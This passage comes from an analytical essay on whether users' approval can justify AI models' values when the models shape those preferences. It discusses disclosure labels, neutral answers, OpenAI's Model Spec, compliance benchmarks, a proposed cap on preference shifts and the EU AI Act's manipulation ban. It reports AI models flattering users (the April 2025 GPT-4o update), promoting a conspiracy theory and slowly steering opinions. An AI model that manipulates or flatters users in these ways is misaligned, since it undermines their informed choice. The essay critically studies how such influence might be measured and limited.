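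The same applies to a whole market. Suppose 100 people can choose between a candid model and a gentle one. Thirty would prefer the candid model whichever they had used, 20 would prefer the gentle one whichever they had used, and the other 50 would come to prefer whichever they had used for a year. If everyone starts with the candid model, 80 people end up preferring it, while 70 end up preferring the gentle one if everyone starts with that, so either provider could claim a large majority. Of the candid model's 80 supporters, 30 would prefer it wherever they had started. The preferences of the other 50 show only that they can be content with it, as they would have been with the gentle one.

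How much support a provider needs should depend on what it wants to justify. Even Grace's approval is probably enough to justify a chatbot's tone with her, since she can change it whenever she likes. The provider would need much stronger evidence to justify the values of a model that ranks job applications, because most applicants never chose it and can't switch it off.

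## Ways to protect user choice from the models' own influence

Users' approval would carry more weight if models influenced them less, or if a provider could show that they would have approved without that influence. Some remedies try to meet one of these conditions, while others only help people find the model that suits their current preferences, whatever shaped them.

### Telling users about a model's slant

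Disclosing a model's political leaning makes users' choices better evidence of their preferences. If a user doesn't know that his chatbot favors one party, his subscription is no evidence that he likes that leaning. A label would let him take it into account when choosing a chatbot.

Labeling a model's leanings does little to protect users' preferences from its influence, since warnings about biased writing assistants didn't stop people's attitudes from shifting. A label is therefore more useful before someone picks a model than while they are using it. People seem to use such information when choosing a model, since most liberals and most conservatives picked the fact-checking bot whose listed outlets matched their politics.

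A label that reports a model's effects on people would be more useful than a list of its opinions, which only partly predict how it slants the texts it edits. The label could report, for example, that users' views on immigration moved three points further than those of similar people who didn't use the model. The hard part of producing such a label would be measuring the shift.

The person who needs the label may not be the one who chose the model. The Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) rules for its models' behaviour, gives the example of a developer who builds an app on an OpenAI model and instructs the model to oppose affirmative action. Under these rules, the model should argue against the policy if a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction. The rules are stricter for ChatGPT itself, where outside customisation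 must not introduce biases that could keep users from forming informed opinions.

Guidance from the Trump administration is stricter about hidden slants. Hall quotes it in his essay for Free Systems as saying that developers should not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompted them or can readily find them.

### Neutral answers and openly chosen perspectives

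Hall's prototype, which answers a political question neutrally before offering openly ideological versions, also helps users' choices reveal their preferences. Seeing the neutral answer first gives those preferences some protection from the model's influence as well. To produce that answer, Hall sent Gemini the user's question along with the instructions on political neutrality that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give their own models.

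Hall sketches three ways to build this into a commercial chatbot and finds a weakness in each. The chatbot could end a neutral answer with an invitation to hear a particular viewpoint, but users might rarely accept. It could print answers from two viewpoints side by side, but users might find that tiresome, and someone has to pick the viewpoints. Or it could ask users to choose a viewpoint before discussing politics. This would make the choice most explicit, but it would annoy people who mostly want help with other things, and they might forget what they had chosen.

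Choosing in advance has a large advantage because the user decides before the slanted model can change her, as the doctor did when she compared chatbots before talking to them. The advantage disappears when the user renews her choice a year later. Hall asks how often people should have to choose again, and a provider could also return them to neutral answers for a while before each new choice. If a perspective's influence faded as fast as the effects of persuasive conversations did in experiments, a month of neutral answers would remove more than half of it.

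Nobody has tested any of this on real users. Hall lists open questions, including whether people would end up better informed and how much less time they would spend on the service if a company asked them to choose.

Neutrality is also hard to define. Under OpenAI's rules, a model should normally take no stance on euthanasia but should say clearly that slavery is wrong, so someone has to decide which moral questions are settled. On contested topics, the model should give each position space in proportion to its evidence and to how widely people accept it. But if models affect what people accept, a position that gains support from their answers will get more space in later ones. A model could therefore slowly amplify a slant even while following the rule.

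The selection of perspectives on the menu can also steer people. One reader of Hall's essay asked why the prototype's five perspectives included none for greens or social democrats. Hall suggests that companies could ask political groups to write their own perspectives, let anyone publish one, or base them on the writings of well-known politicians. Users can at least easily discount a perspective that a party has openly written, as they would an advertisement. But the menu appears only when someone asks a political question, so Grace, who never asked about the death penalty, wouldn't have seen it.

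### Developers' rules against steering

A rule against influencing users directly addresses the premise that their preferences don't depend on the models. OpenAI's Model Spec says a model must never steer a user in pursuit of "an agenda of its own". OpenAI counts psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, selective emphasis and refusing to discuss a controversial topic as steering. It updated the Model Spec in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to this rule.

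In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions to deliberately make ChatGPT less objective. It also says it intends to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the service that doesn't benefit them. It adds that only an explicit instruction should change a model's objectivity. A chatbot that became partisan because it had guessed a user's politics from old conversations would break that rule.

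These are good rules, but they are aimed mainly at a model with an agenda. If Grace's chatbot changed her without anyone intending it, it isn't obvious that the chatbot had one. OpenAI also admits that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can teach behaviour that nobody wanted. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users was one example.

In *SpecEval*, outside researchers (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 16 models follow their developers' rules. A language model wrote 20 test prompts for each rule, and other models judged the answers. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but did worse on the rule against political manipulation. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, and the judges sometimes applied the rules too literally. For example, they marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR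 in an emergency because the rule's wording called for generic advice.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports more recent figures from OpenAI's own test. Compliance with the Model Spec rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The test uses 596 prompts to cover 225 separate points, an average of fewer than three prompts each. The prompts represent simple everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

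*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson et al., 2025) tested something closer to influence on values. Simulated users stated an odd value, such as a devotion to palindromes, and faced a decision in which following it meant giving up something ordinary, such as money. A model scored well if it helped them act on the odd value and badly if it nudged them away from it. Of the 25 models tested, Anthropic's supported human agency the most overall but did worst on this part.

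The odd values limited how much the models' moral and safety training affected the results, but they also make the scores hard to interpret. A friend would also lose points for asking "are you sure?" before someone gave up a large sum for a palindrome. A model that went along with everything would score very well, although it might be the most likely to entrench a user's views.

These tests graded single answers or short exchanges, and none measured whether users changed. A model with a small, steady difference in emphasis could pass all of them and still change its users over a year. To show that it followed the rule, a company would have to study its users over time as well as test its models.

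### Hearing from several models

Competition among influences would make a user's preferences depend less on any one provider. The theorems about competing chatbots assumed fixed values, but the earlier example of a user whose phone came with a model she wouldn't have chosen shows how competition might also protect values that can change. She started at 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model on her phone, at 1, pulled her past the midpoint. Suppose she divides her time equally between that model and its rival at 0. Each period then moves her by

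(*r*/2)(1 − *x*) + (*r*/2)(0 − *x*) = *r*(0.5 − *x*)

where *x* is her current position and *r* is the strength of a model's pull. She drifts towards 0.5 but never passes it, so the default no longer decides which model she prefers.

This remedy is limited because, by the same calculation, using several models pulls her towards their average, which may be far from where she began. If the two models stood at 0.6 and 1, she would drift towards 0.8. Each model would limit the other's influence on her, but neither would protect her from the views they shared, and several of the major models had much in common on Swedish political issues.

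There is some evidence that getting a second view helps, since a rebuttal undid the effect of a chatbot that had promoted a conspiracy theory. But most people don't use models to get a second view. Even those who use several assistants often use each one for different tasks. Someone who codes with Claude and plans meals with ChatGPT gets only one model's view on each subject, so she can't check one against the other.

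### A limit on how far a model may move someone

Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on how far a model may move a person's preferences from their baseline, the path they would have taken without it. Call the distance from that path at time *t* the gap, *g*ₜ. The model must then satisfy two conditions:

*g*₀ + *g*₁ + … + *g*_T ≤ *B*

*g*ₜ ≤ δ at every time *t*

*B* is a budget for the total shift over the whole period, and δ is a cap on the gap at each step.

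Suppose a woman rates the importance of candour at 70 out of 100, and would keep that rating without a chatbot. The budget over four months is 12 points and the cap is 5. The table gives the gap each of three invented chatbots would cause.

| Chatbot | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | Allowed |
| Early | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | Breaks the budget |
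| Brief | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | Breaks the cap |

The gradual and early chatbots both leave her 4 points from where she would have been, but the budget allows only one of them because it adds up the gaps from every month, counting a lasting change again each time. Even a permanent one-point shift would use up the 12 points in a year. Over a long enough period, the budget rules out almost any lasting change, including one she is glad of.

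Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but as written, it limits how far a chatbot can move a user. A chatbot could move someone 5 points in one afternoon and still comply. To limit speed, the rule would have to restrict how much the gap grows from one step to the next. With a limit of 2 points a month, only a chatbot that moved the user gradually would pass. That would give people more time to notice a change, but slow changes are harder to notice, as with a chatbot that becomes slightly more flattering every month.

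Averages can also hide a model's influence. The formula compares average preferences with and without the model, and an auditor would probably estimate them from groups of users. Suppose a chatbot that echoes its users moves 50 supporters of gun control 5 points further in favour and 50 opponents 5 points further against. The measured gap is zero because the average hasn't changed, although all 100 people have moved. The auditor would need to calculate the gap separately for people who started with different views.

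The proposal usefully treats beliefs and preferences separately. If the woman learned that her chatbot invents references and left it for that reason, the change wouldn't count against the budget. A separate condition on beliefs requires that a model not increase, on average, a person's factual errors about matters that affect what she wants. This condition looks achievable, since telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. The limits on preferences are much further from being usable. Kanwal and Tran only sketch them, and don't specify the values of *B* and δ, how to measure the gap, or which baseline to use.

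### Why the baseline is hard to define

By the fourth month, the gradual chatbot has brought the woman down to 66. Whether that is acceptable depends on what we compare it with. If she would have stayed at 70 without any chatbot, the gap is 4, within the cap of 5. If she would otherwise have talked her problems over with a blunt friend and risen to 73, the gap is 7 and the chatbot breaks the rule. If she would have used a rival chatbot that took her to 65, the gap is 1.

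None of these comparisons is correct in every case. Kanwal and Tran say that the baseline should depend on context, and that for an educational system it might be a human tutor. They concede that a path without intervention is a bad standard when it leads to addiction or violence, since a model that helped someone off that path would use up its budget by doing good. A provider free to choose its baseline would be tempted to compare itself with a rival that leaned the same way, and would then measure hardly any influence.

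One way around this is to record people's preferences before they use the model and count only those, since the model can't have influenced them. But a system that always followed those preferences would ignore everything people learned later. Asking people what they prefer also affects their answers. Research that Kanwal and Tran review suggests that people often work out their preferences while answering. For example, they favour the same medical treatment more when a doctor describes it by how many patients survive than by how many die.

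Researchers could also study people who don't use the model. Those who avoid chatbots by choice probably differ from users in other ways, so researchers would have to decide at random who goes without. Kanwal and Tran cite a study that did this with Facebook before the 2018 American elections. People who lost access followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. A similar study could take a chatbot away from some of its users for a month and then ask what they want from one. It would detect only influences that fade quickly. People without the chatbot would also still read what others had written with it, so the comparison would understate its effect.

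A better test might be to assign new users to rival models at random and let them all choose between the models after a year. In the earlier market of 100 people, 30% of those who started with the gentle model would switch to the candid one. The candid model's provider could then claim 30% support, because that share would choose its model whichever one they started with. This assumes that using a model never makes anyone prefer the other one.

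Such a test compares two models with each other, so it needs no agreed baseline. But rival companies would have to cooperate, and the one with the most loyal customers would have the most to lose, so a regulator or a university would probably have to run it.

### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems outright, and its ban took effect on 2 February 2025. The text of Article 5(1)(a), which *AgenticEval* (2025) quotes, covers selling such a system, putting it into service and using it. The ban applies only if all of the following are true:

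- The system uses subliminal techniques that people can't consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- Their aim or effect is to distort the behaviour of a person or group materially, by "appreciably impairing" the ability to make an informed decision.
- Someone therefore takes a decision that they would not have taken otherwise.
- This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

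A company can break this law without meaning to distort anyone's behaviour, since the effect is enough. The wording is less clear about whether a technique that a model learned in training, and that no one designed, could count as purposefully manipulative.

The ban is narrow because it requires both a decision and significant harm. It might well cover a therapy chatbot that deceived its users into taking dangerous drugs. It probably wouldn't cover Ruth's writing assistant, even though the assistant's instructions were hidden, because a changed opinion about the death penalty isn't in itself a decision that does significant harm. It probably also wouldn't cover a chatbot whose user renews her subscription because a year of flattery has made her like flattery. The ban therefore protects people from the worst manipulation but does almost nothing about the circular kind of approval.

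Developers could hold their models to a stricter standard than the law does. *AgenticEval*, which turns regulations into safety tests for language models, derives from the article a rule against any purposeful manipulation of users' decisions. Under this rule, impaired choice and possible harm make a violation worse, whereas the law requires both for there to be a violation.

### Elections, panels and expert rules

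If the market can't give a model's values enough authority, other procedures might. They can include people who never chose the model, such as applicants whose letters it ranks, and give a student as much say as a company with ten thousand subscriptions. But voters, panel members and experts use chatbots too, so their preferences aren't independent of the models either.

Elections may be especially exposed to influence. In the experiments on voters, chatbots moved opinion on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs much further than support for presidential candidates. A referendum on the values of AI models would probably resemble the ballot measure, because few people have settled views on the subject. The companies whose products would carry the debate would also have a direct interest in the result. A vote also imposes one answer on everyone. In the market of 100 people, the 20 who always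 want a gentle model can have one, but in an election they could lose it. Hall's plan reduces this problem by putting only the central guardrails to a vote and leaving the rest to users.

A citizens' panel, a small group that organisers choose at random and pay to study a question, can take precautions that an electorate can't. Its members could agree to work without chatbots and meet over several months. If the influence of past conversations faded as it did in the experiments, most of it would be gone by the time they voted, though slower changes in their values would remain. Random selection and pay would ease Elster's worry that people who volunteer for such discussions come mostly from privileged groups, although those selected can still refuse.

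Experts know more about some relevant facts, such as whether flattery harms people over time. But those facts don't settle how much comfort a user should give up for candour. Experts may also depend on the companies for data or income. OpenAI's Model Spec is already close to a set of expert rules. According to OpenAI, any employee can propose a change, staff from many departments approve the final text, and the company collects public feedback as advice. It argues that one benefit of written rules is that changes to them have to be explicit.

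Public debate helps protect user choice because preferences are tested partly by people whom the same provider didn't influence. A user who picks a chatbot never has to explain her choice, but in a debate people have to give reasons, and others who don't share those reasons can reply. This works less well if most participants prepare with the same model, because an objection the model never mentions might not occur to any of them.

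Replacing the panel's members each year also helps. When a provider counts renewals, it counts the customers who have used its model longest, while those who disliked it have left. A rotating panel would keep bringing in people who use other models or none, and a company would find it harder to win over the panel by courting the same few people. Rotation can't correct a slant that has already reached the whole population.

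Being able to reverse a choice protects users less than it seems to, because people tend to favour what they have. Suppose a country's schools adopt a gentle tutoring chatbot and promise to review it after five years. By then, most parents, teachers and pupils may find the old, stricter one unpleasant, as Helen did with hers, and the reviewers will approve the decision whichever chatbot was better. The review would be a better safeguard if some schools, chosen at random, had kept the stricter tutor, because the reviewers could then hear from people used to each.
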